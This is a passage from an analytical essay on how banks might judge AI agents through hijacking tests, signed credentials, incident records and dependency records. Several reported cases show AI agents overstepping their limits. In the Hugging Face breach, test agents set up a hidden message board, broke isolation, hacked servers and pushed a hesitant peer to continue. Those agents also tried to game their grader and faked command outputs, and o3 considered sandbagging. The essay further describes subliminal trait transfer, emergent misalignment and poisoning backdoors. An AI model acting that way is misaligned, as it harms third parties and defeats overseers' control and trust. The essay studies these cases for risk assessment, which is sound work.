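The scaffold can change results a good deal. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffolding and computing budget. On the mathematics tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10 percent, and that instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold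 and the model's provider sometimes contradicted one another.

All of these measure capability, but resistance to hijacking is probably at least as sensitive to the scaffold, since the scaffold determines what the agent reads and what it can do afterwards.

The tested systems also differed in their safeguards outside the model. In the security tests, CAISI ran the closed American models with their developers' protections switched on, as the public gets them. These can include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what goes in and out of the model. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other open-weight models without any additions, as someone who downloaded them would. This fairly reflects the defaults, but some of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models may be due to the safeguards and not the models. A deployer could add a filter to GLM-5.2 and get an agent that is harder to hijack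 than its score suggests. The centre also did not test GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, and warns that results there might differ, especially on security.

Adaptive attackers are harder to account for. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public attacks, but it was hijacked sooner than the closed American models when a program searched for new ones. A developer can train a model to withstand known attacks, so a good score on those may reflect that training more than the model's resistance to new attacks. CAISI also reports that, in the competition, attacks developed against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. Testing a strong model with attacks developed against weak ones will therefore tend to overstate its resistance. A bank that accepts many different agents also has to expect that an attacker who can hijack the most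 resistant one can probably hijack others.

Models may also behave differently if they can tell that they are being tested. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should deliberately give wrong answers. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, and a score based only on its answers would not have shown that it had considered this. For hijacking, the worry would be that a model recognises an office full of invented emails as a test and is more careful there than in a real office. Neither case shows this, since both are about hiding ability. A bank could guard against it to some extent by planting harmless test instructions among a deployer's real documents, with permission, and watching what the agent does.

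Benchmarks can also be faulty. CAISI built a tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a task by using an answer from the internet, and one in which o3 had. Scoring errors can also make results too low. One bug in a test suite called HCAST lowered the result for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent, according to Kirgis and colleagues. They also re-examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves a simulated airline's customers, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led it to understate, by nearly 50 percent, how often the leading agents could complete a task in all five attempts.

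In a hijacking test, an agent that isn't capable enough to finish the attacker's task can look resistant. Bhatt and colleagues noticed a similar problem with models that write unusable code. HijackEval reduces the problem by also recording partly successful attacks.

The choice of benchmarks can mislead even if each benchmark is sound. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 about level with American models that were two months old. On CAISI's suite, which was fixed before CAISI saw any results, V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. If deployers can choose which tests go on the card, a bank should expect the same kind of selection in security results.

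Finally, some losses don't involve an attacker. Kirgis and colleagues give examples of agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A bank that screened agents only for how easily they are hijacked would still accept requests from these agents.

A model-level score is still useful. A model that follows planted instructions a third of the time in a simple test is a poor foundation for a payment agent, and I expect most agents built on it to be easier to hijack than average unless the deployer has worked hard on safeguards. We can conclude much less from a good score, because the deployer can undo the model's resistance with a careless scaffold and attackers have good reason to look for weaknesses the testers missed.

 

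### A capability score where a security score should be

A bank that asks for evidence may get evidence about the wrong thing. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which agents carry signed credentials and show them to one another before they interact. An issuer checks an agent's claims about its origin, model, tools and compliance with regulations, then signs the ones it confirms. It tests the agent's abilities with standard benchmarks for the agent's declared field.

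The paper includes a sample credential. It gives the agent a rating of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a test of how well agents complete tasks, along with four component scores:

| Component | Score |
|---|---|
| Planning in a simulated household | 0.82 |
| Tool use in a simulated web shop | 0.75 |
| Working with an operating system | 0.68 |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | 0.89 |

The rating is the simple average of the four scores, so a high score on puzzles can make up for a lower one on operating system tasks. The credential also links to the full test report and contains a hash of the test data. This is good evidence by the standards of the 2024 proposal, because it has a named issuer, a version number and a signature, and anyone can follow the link to check the details.

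But the credential includes no security test, and Xu and colleagues accurately label it a capability assessment. If a bank's policy required only a "signed evaluation, score above 0.75", the bookkeeper's agent would pass because it is good at shopping and puzzles. An agent that is better at using tools may even be better at carrying out an attacker's instructions once it has accepted them. Scores with "cyber" in the heading can be misread in the same way. CAISI's score of 32 percent for the Chinese model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench measures how far the model gets in building working attacks on software, so a higher score does not mean a safer agent.

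The other checks in AgentDID would not catch a hijacking either. Before an interaction, the verifier can send the agent a small task to see whether it is online and can use its tools. An agent that has read the doctored invoice would complete this task normally. The verifier can also compare hashes to confirm that both sides have the same record of their conversation, but the invoice would presumably not be part of the agent's conversation with the bank. The issuer checks the agent's model by looking for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text it generates, but only when it issues the credential, so it would not notice a later switch of models.

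The format could hold a security result with little change, since the benchmark's name, version and score are ordinary fields. An issuer could not run HijackEval, which is private, but could run AgentDojo, including its banking scenarios. To be useful to the bank, the credential would also need a short expiry date and a record of which scaffold and safeguards the issuer tested, whether the attacks were fixed or adapted to the agent, and how many tries the attacker had.

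## Incident records: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Testers can only measure how an agent copes with attacks they thought to try. The 2024 proposal also included previous incidents on the agent card, so a bank could see what agents built on the same system had done to real services. In one of the best-documented incidents so far, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

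### From the break-in to the full reports

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and on an internal research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It kept the agents on isolated computers without direct internet access and intended each agent to work alone.

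Many of the tasks may have been impossible. In its technical report, OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and later found a way onto the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they used Hugging Face credentials already exposed online and flaws in the company's systems to get into its servers. They took more credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

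METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. At that point, the company could tell from more than 17,000 logged events that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model was behind it. It suggested either a hosted model with its restrictions bypassed or an open-weight model. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

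On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to look into its own test agents. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. Hugging Face said that two of these matched stolen credentials, and OpenAI told the company that the test agents were probably involved. OpenAI made this public on 21 July. The full reports came out on 26 August.

Suppose the bookkeeper's deployer had built its payment agent on GPT-5.6 Sol and wanted an honest incident entry on the card. It could have written roughly this:

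| Date | What people knew | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face was detecting an intrusion | None |
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, model unknown | None, because nobody could connect it with a model |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face had connected the breach with OpenAI's agents | None, unless OpenAI told its customers privately |
| 21 July | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were involved, in a test with reduced safeguards | "Involved in the Hugging Face breach, during an internal test, safeguards reduced" |
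| 28 July | The unreleased model was a research prototype, and agents had also used four accounts on other services | The same, plus the other accounts |
| 26 August | About 5 percent of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and there had been warning signs since May | The same, plus the model's share, the likely causes and the earlier events |

For the first ten days after the break-in, then, the card would have shown nothing, even if everyone had acted in good faith.

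The July entry would also have needed a correction. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it, and OpenAI's later account is closer to this. The agents could already produce the right answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would check how they had got them, which it did not.

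The correction matters to a bank because an agent that falsifies records of its own actions threatens any evidence that relies on logs. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they had, in which agents had faked the output of a command. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs. The outside researchers published before seeing OpenAI's report, so they could not address the difference.

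OpenAI could have started the record earlier. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated piece of research used exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. Around that time, an internal team also saw some of the agents' messages and forbidden internet use. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert decided that they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package store and took the store offline. It restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. OpenAI says it has found no link between the May activity and the July breach, but Hugging Face would presumably have wanted to know about the May activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

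### Would a record have kept the agents out?

Public documentation probably would not have helped Hugging Face decide whether to accept the agents' requests, even if OpenAI had published everything it knew in May. The internal model that did most of the damage would have had no public card, because OpenAI never released it. The agents also used the tokens of real Hugging Face users, so an account check like those Mercury and Stripe rely on would have linked their requests to ordinary customers.

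Hugging Face had some barriers unrelated to the model. It rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, and they looked for ways around the block. Others asked for access to private datasets, and a few got it. To keep all of them out with agent cards, Hugging Face would have had to demand a valid ID with every request, including those from human users' own scripts.

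No service appears to have announced afterwards that it would refuse or limit agents because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face replaced credentials, closed the flaws and tightened its server controls, all of which guard against attackers of any kind. It also joined an OpenAI programme that gives security teams wider use of the company's models for defence, so the breach led it to use OpenAI's models more. The restrictions on the internal model came from OpenAI. By 23 July, it had reported shutting down all work that used that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model and of models derived from it.

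This reaction seems reasonable for GPT-5.6 Sol. A ban would have cut off many honest customers because of what a few agents did in unusual conditions. But services could have asked deployers which safeguards they used, or required human confirmation for risky actions until the full reports came out. As far as is publicly known, no service took these steps either.

### How much carries over to other agents on the same model

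After the breach, METR published a list of questions that investigators should ask about any such incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the questions include which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. A bank would need the same information to decide whether the incident is relevant to the bookkeeper's agent.

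The agents were in an unusually difficult test. Only 22 percent of the ExploitGym tasks had never been solved, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer it let them work on a task. An agent that pays invoices rarely faces an impossible task, although it might if a supplier's account no longer exists. A sensible deployer would also not let it keep trying for days.

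OpenAI had also removed safeguards. In its preliminary experiments after the breach, agents running ExploitGym with ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt were more than 100 times less likely to compromise other systems. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this figure, and the scope OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood did not include the effectiveness of safeguards. Even if the figure is right, it applies to OpenAI's scaffold, not the one the bookkeeper's deployer uses.

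The version of the model involved in an incident also matters. On 28 July, OpenAI stated that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. Its August report adds that on 19 July, agents on another internal model used material left over from the earlier attacks to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. This model was from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next product, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. It is not obvious whether Astra's card should mention this, but I would include it with a label such as "same family, different post-training". A bank could ignore the entry if it seemed irrelevant, but wouldn't know to ask about the incident if the card left it out.

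OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended weakness, and no human told them to attack Hugging Face, but they took requests and assignments from one another. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. I think these exchanges between agents are the part of the incident most relevant to the bookkeeper, because a planted line in an invoice is also an instruction from someone with no authority to give it. The evidence is indirect, since OpenAI had trained some of its models to work with other agents, and messages from other agents may have influenced them more than text in a document would.

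From 25 to 28 July, a few days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own tests. Agents attempting a cybersecurity challenge acted against real people and organisations on the internet. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the most serious case as an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and that AISI knew of no real-world harm.

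AISI had switched off some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their models, and had deliberately given the agents internet access. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither model is sold in that configuration. AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI thought clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour.

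The bookkeeper doesn't give her agent a list of forbidden actions either. She asks it to pay an invoice and assumes that it will not, for example, log in with a colleague's password if her own fails. An agent that stays within bounds only when someone spells them out is therefore a risk in ordinary use. AISI's result is a poor estimate of how large that risk is, because safeguards were missing and the task was to attack computers.

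### Counts without a denominator

AISI ran its challenge 122 times on seven models. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents, spread across 10 of the runs (about 8 percent). Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes a breakdown of 17 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Comparing the 17 actions by Mythos 5 with the 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol requires knowing how many of the 122 runs each model had. If Mythos 5 had 60 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 6, the rates would be 0.28 and 0.33 actions per run, and GPT-5.6 Sol would look slightly worse. If each had 17 runs, the rates would be 1.0 and 0.12, and Mythos 5 would look more than eight times as dangerous.

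About 95 percent of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on the internal model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, or roughly 665 and 35 agents. These figures don't show which model's agents were more likely to join the attack, because that depends on how many of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched ran on each model. If it launched 10,000 on each, 6.7 percent of the internal model's agents joined, compared with 0.35 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If it launched 19,000 on the internal model and 1,000 on GPT-5.6 Sol, the share is 3.5 percent for both.

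The number of requests varies much more than this in ordinary use. Suppose a popular model has 5 known incidents in 100 million requests, and a less popular one has 1 in 1 million. A card that listed only the number of incidents would make the popular model look five times as bad, but the less popular model's incident rate is 20 times as high (1 per million requests, compared with 0.05).

A bank shouldn't rely too heavily on the 20-fold difference, because a single incident is weak evidence about a rate. Even if the two models were equally safe, there would be about a 6 percent chance that at least one of the six incidents involved the less popular one.

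The Hugging Face breach could be counted as 1 incident or 700. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents on the message board at the height of the attack joined in, most of them soon after others had shown that it worked, so the agents did not act independently. Counting 700 incidents would exaggerate how often agents start such attacks, and counting 1 would hide how quickly one agent's discovery can spread, so a card could give both numbers.

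Developers and large deployers know how many requests their models handle but have no particular reason to publish the numbers. If agents' requests carried an identifier for the underlying system, a bank could work out a rate for its own service. For rare events, it would probably need to pool its figures with other banks'.

### Finding the cause and filing the entry

A bare count also mixes up incidents that could happen again with incidents that could not. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to separate the causes, modelled on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It has three categories, which can be applied to the Hugging Face breach as follows:

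| Category | What it covers | In the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt, scaffold | Training had sometimes rewarded the internal model for probing its surroundings, and some safeguards were off |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information the agent meets | Impossible tasks, a shared package store, exposed credentials, messages from other agents |
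| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Agents misjudged how the scorer worked, and some noted that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued |

The term "cognitive" here refers only to visible mistakes and does not imply that agents think as people do. The categories can overlap, and a single incident usually has causes in all three.

System factors are the most useful for deciding whether to accept an agent's requests, because a training flaw may affect every agent on the same base model, while an exposed password affects only the place where someone left it. OpenAI's published training figures come from a run that contributed to the internal model, so they do not establish how far GPT-5.6 Sol behaves the same way.

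To find the cause, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used. Ezell and colleagues say every report should include the exact model and system version, a list of the tools, and logs with sensitive parts removed. They say companies should also keep the full logs, including the model's written reasoning, and a record of each change to the model or scaffold, in case investigators ask for them.

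Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data, much like the doctored invoice. The public notices describe what happened, but not whether Copilot failed to recognise the planted text as untrusted or recognised it and complied anyway. A bank couldn't tell from them whether Microsoft's fix would stop similar attacks.

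Public databases contain even less. The AI Incident Database takes its cases mostly from news articles. It sorts them by the sector where the system was used, the type of risk (such as privacy or security), the type of harm, and whether the incident happened during development or deployment. It also has a method for assigning a technical cause from public information, but the resulting labels are broad. For instance, a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities were classified as "distributional bias". According to Ezell and colleagues, the database has no activity logs, system details or information about tools. A bank could therefore use it to learn that agents sometimes leak data, but not that a particular version of a model does so when it reads email.

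The definition of an incident can leave events out too. The OECD, which also tracks AI incidents, calls an event an incident if it leads to harm and a hazard if it plausibly could. AISI's 19 actions did no known harm, so most of them would probably be hazards. A card that listed only incidents under this definition would omit them, even though a code host would want to know about an attempt to put malicious code into an open-source project. Aviation investigators collect near-misses because events that harm no one can still be useful to know about.

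### Reporting late, or not at all

Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, but not every service does. In June 2026, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and the Australian government in September. For about two months, neither OpenAI nor the government could have recorded the incident on a card, and for some time after that only OpenAI could have.

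Evidence can also be lost during a long delay. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detects a violation of its rules. A company that kept its logs for only 30 days would have deleted its June logs before August began. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents have access to sensitive tools or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

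Public records could penalize companies for monitoring their agents closely. Suppose two developers each have 10 incidents in 100 million requests. One monitors its agents closely and reports 8 of them, and the other reports 1. A bank that accepts agents with at most 0.05 reported incidents per million requests would reject the careful developer, at 0.08, and accept the careless one, at 0.01. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers already have poor incentives to share what they find. Reporting is mostly voluntary, apart from legal duties such as the EU's requirement that providers of the most capable models report serious incidents.

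I think the worry is serious enough that a bank should not base its decision on raw counts of self-reported incidents. Reports from the services that agents have harmed are harder to suppress. Hugging Face published its disclosure before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and without it OpenAI might have taken longer to find out. Confidential reporting could help with other incidents if the body that receives the reports publishes incident rates for each model version without the details. Outside investigators are another option, although OpenAI set the period that METR and Redwood could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the transcripts.

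A bank could also judge how a developer handles incidents, for example by requiring it to tell an affected service within three days of finding out. OpenAI would have met this requirement in the Hugging Face breach, because it told Hugging Face on the same day that it made the connection. The Medicare case would probably have failed it. This rule alone would favour companies that monitor little and so find out late or never, so the bank would also need to look at the time between an event and its discovery. That was about nine days for the Hugging Face breach and about two months for the Medicare portal.

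## Dependencies and training: Cursor's undisclosed base model and traits passed between models

The 2024 proposal's last two entries for the underlying system, dependencies and training, cover how developers made that system. A bank can test an agent or hear about its incidents, but it usually has to rely on the developers to learn what they built the agent from, and they do not always disclose this.

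### The model behind Composer 2

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI agents that write and change software. In March 2026, Cursor released its own model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Accounts differ on who discovered this. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Kimi employees discovered it by examining the model. Cursor had confirmed the connection by 21 March.

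Cursor was criticised for not disclosing its base model, but the licence does not seem to have been a problem. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's public reply, which congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing used to train the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. A code host can't tell from this figure how much of Kimi K2.5's behaviour survived, since the extra training could have changed the model's coding style a great deal and its reaction to planted instructions hardly at all. Handy AI reports in the newsletter *Model Drop* that the next version, Composer 2.5, reused the same base and was released without a system card.

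Knowing the base model would still have helped a code host. The host could have looked up tests and incidents involving Kimi K2.5. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that agents built on the same model could share vulnerabilities, so it would make sense to test Composer 2 with attacks that work on Kimi K2.5. If someone later found a serious flaw in the base model, the host would also know which agents to check.

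The host could not have worked out Composer 2's attack success rate this way. The additional training made even Composer 2's ordinary benchmark results differ from those of Kimi K2.5. The host also could not conclude that customers' code was going to Moonshot, since one company can run a model that another company trained.

Knowing the base model is probably most useful to a provider that deals with many agents. Suppose a bank accepts ten agents, and each has a 2 percent chance of a serious undiscovered flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one agent has one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, but the chance that all ten do is negligible. If all ten share a base model and the flaw would be in that model, the chance of a flaw is 2 percent, but it would affect every agent. A bank that knew which agents shared a base model could cap the total amount those agents can move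 in a day. It could not do this by testing each agent separately, because the tests would not identify the shared model.

### Components that change by contract

On 14 August 2026, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company for 60 billion dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. PC-Tablet's *OpenAI Cuts Model Access for Coding App Cursor Following SpaceX Acquisition* reports that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel if Cursor changed owners.

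OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives reasons unrelated to how Cursor's agents behave. The company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, and it pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it. It also cited Musk's testimony under oath. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that Musk admitted in this testimony that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models.

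Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI accounted for about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic and that he was in talks to resolve the matter. Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude models in Cursor. OpenAI also planned to withhold its future models, including Astra, in the meantime, but customers could still reach OpenAI's models from Cursor by using their own account key or a cloud service such as Microsoft Azure.

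An agent card for Cursor as a whole would have to list models from Anthropic, Google, SpaceX and OpenAI as well as Cursor's own Composer. A dispute between two companies could change the list, even if Cursor's programmers had not altered the scaffold.

The bookkeeper's deployer could lose its supplier in the same way and have to move her agent to another model. OpenAI gave SpaceX 76 days' notice, which is long enough to test a replacement. A bank could require deployers to pass on such notices before a planned switch, but it would need other means to detect an undeclared switch.

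### What a dependency record lists

Software companies can already record a program's components in a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list that usually gives each component's name, version, supplier, licence and hash. If somebody finds a flaw in a widely used library, a company with good lists can quickly identify which of its products contain that library. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

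Both formats now cover AI models. CycloneDX has a component type for them, with fields for the architecture, datasets, test results and known limitations. It also has a "pedigree" section for a component's ancestors, where Cursor could have listed Kimi K2.5 as an ancestor of Composer 2. SPDX has fields for AI systems and datasets, and can link a model to its training and test data.

Ecosystem graphs, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, cover many companies. Each dataset, model or application is a point on the graph, and links show which ones depend on which. Following the links forward from Kimi K2.5 would lead to every known product built on it. The maker of a product usually writes its bill of materials, while outsiders can assemble a graph from public information. A graph can therefore include companies that never publish a bill of materials, but it could not have linked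 Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5 before somebody noticed the connection.

These records leave out much of what someone would need to judge an agent. CycloneDX requires only a name and a type for each component, so a record that listed Composer 2 with no ancestor would still be valid. The author can declare whether the list is complete, but a careless or dishonest author can get that wrong too. Neither format requires developers to name the models that wrote their training data, or to describe what they rewarded in training and in what order. An entry that names a dataset does not describe each document's contents, and the summary of training content that EU law requires is even less detailed.

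These gaps may matter, because three experiments from 2025 suggest that something left out of the record can sometimes change a model's behaviour a lot.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, a process called distillation. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's traits even when the data has no visible connection to those traits. They called this subliminal learning.

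In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest, without the instruction about the animal. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's far more often than before. The preference passed to the student when both models shared a base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

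Later experiments suggest that a shared base model is important for passing on traits, though not strictly necessary. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher that favoured cats generated the numbers used for training. A student on the same Qwen model then named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, compared with a few percent for a student on Meta's Llama, which had named cats in 0 of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and another model family, OLMo.

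Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this more systematically on small models whose training history is public. They counted a run as a clear success if the student favoured the animal more than every control student did, the controls having learned from an unbiased teacher. When the same Pythia model was both teacher and student, 97 percent of runs succeeded, with a median gain among those of 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, 14 percent succeeded, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

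Ordinary text seems to carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two other 2026 papers in support of this. It matters for cases like xAI's use of OpenAI's outputs, where the two companies presumably use different base models.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they fine-tuned a whole model, though a much smaller one. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt. A student whose teacher loved wolves named them 50.4 percent of the time under the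 system prompt used in training, but 12.9 percent of the time with no system prompt, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model. A trait that passed in training might therefore not show up in a deployer's product, which normally has its own system prompt.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that a model can also pass on more worrying traits, such as a tendency to cheat. They used a chess game that the model could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board. They pushed a teacher model's internal activity towards cheating and had it write number sequences. Student models trained on these numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the same model without the training.

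The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which carry more information than the finished text. A model trained only on another company's published outputs would probably pick up less from its teacher. But developers who distil their own models have the probabilities, and Tang and colleagues note that this kind of training is becoming more common.

A dependency record therefore needs more than a description of the training data such as "number sequences, filtered" or "synthetic text". It would also have to name the teacher model and the base models of both teacher and student. Otherwise, a bank that heard about a fault in one model could not find the agents most likely to have inherited it.

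### Narrow training with broad effects

A developer can also change a model's general behaviour by accident when teaching it a narrow skill. In another 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave malicious advice, deceived the user or expressed a wish to control or harm people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

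The controls suggest that insecure code alone did not cause the effect. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested to learn about security.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 percent on eight questions that the original researchers had chosen after seeing interesting results, but 6 percent on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance. An agent card with only the higher figure would be misleading, and so would a card with only the lower one if the bank's use resembled the eight questions.

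Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. For a model fine-tuned on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment on their test.

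Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, twice each. They had both versions of each model complete 240 sentences three times and compared the results. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were clearly more misaligned after training on insecure code in both runs. Both were among the largest models tested, with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Stopping the training early often avoided the problem. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared.

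Other fine-tuning data may cause more misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment in every model and subject area it covers, at rates between 16.67 and 35 percent. Wang and colleagues found that bad advice had a stronger effect than insecure code, so the choice of training data may explain part of the gap.

Composer 2 is a large model with a lot of additional training on code. None of these experiments shows that Cursor's training had such an effect, and there is no particular reason to think that Cursor trained it on deliberately insecure answers. The experiments do show why a good result for Kimi K2.5 might not hold for Composer 2. Even a perfect record of the base model does not cover the next developer's changes.

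A useful training record would therefore include the subject of the fine-tuning, when the fine-tuning stopped, and whether the developer compared the model before and after. The comparison would have to cover more than one kind of behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier findings that insecure code tends to produce attempts to gain control and privacy violations, while bad advice tends to produce harmful recommendations. Its own benchmark measures eight kinds of behaviour before and after fine-tuning, with a harmless training set as a control for each harmful one. A bank would probably care most about privacy and deception.

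### A backdoor from 250 documents

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. An attacker can create one by poisoning, which means planting documents in the data that developers collect from the public web. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make poisoning very large models impractical.

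Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and larger ones got proportionally more data. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. This was meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

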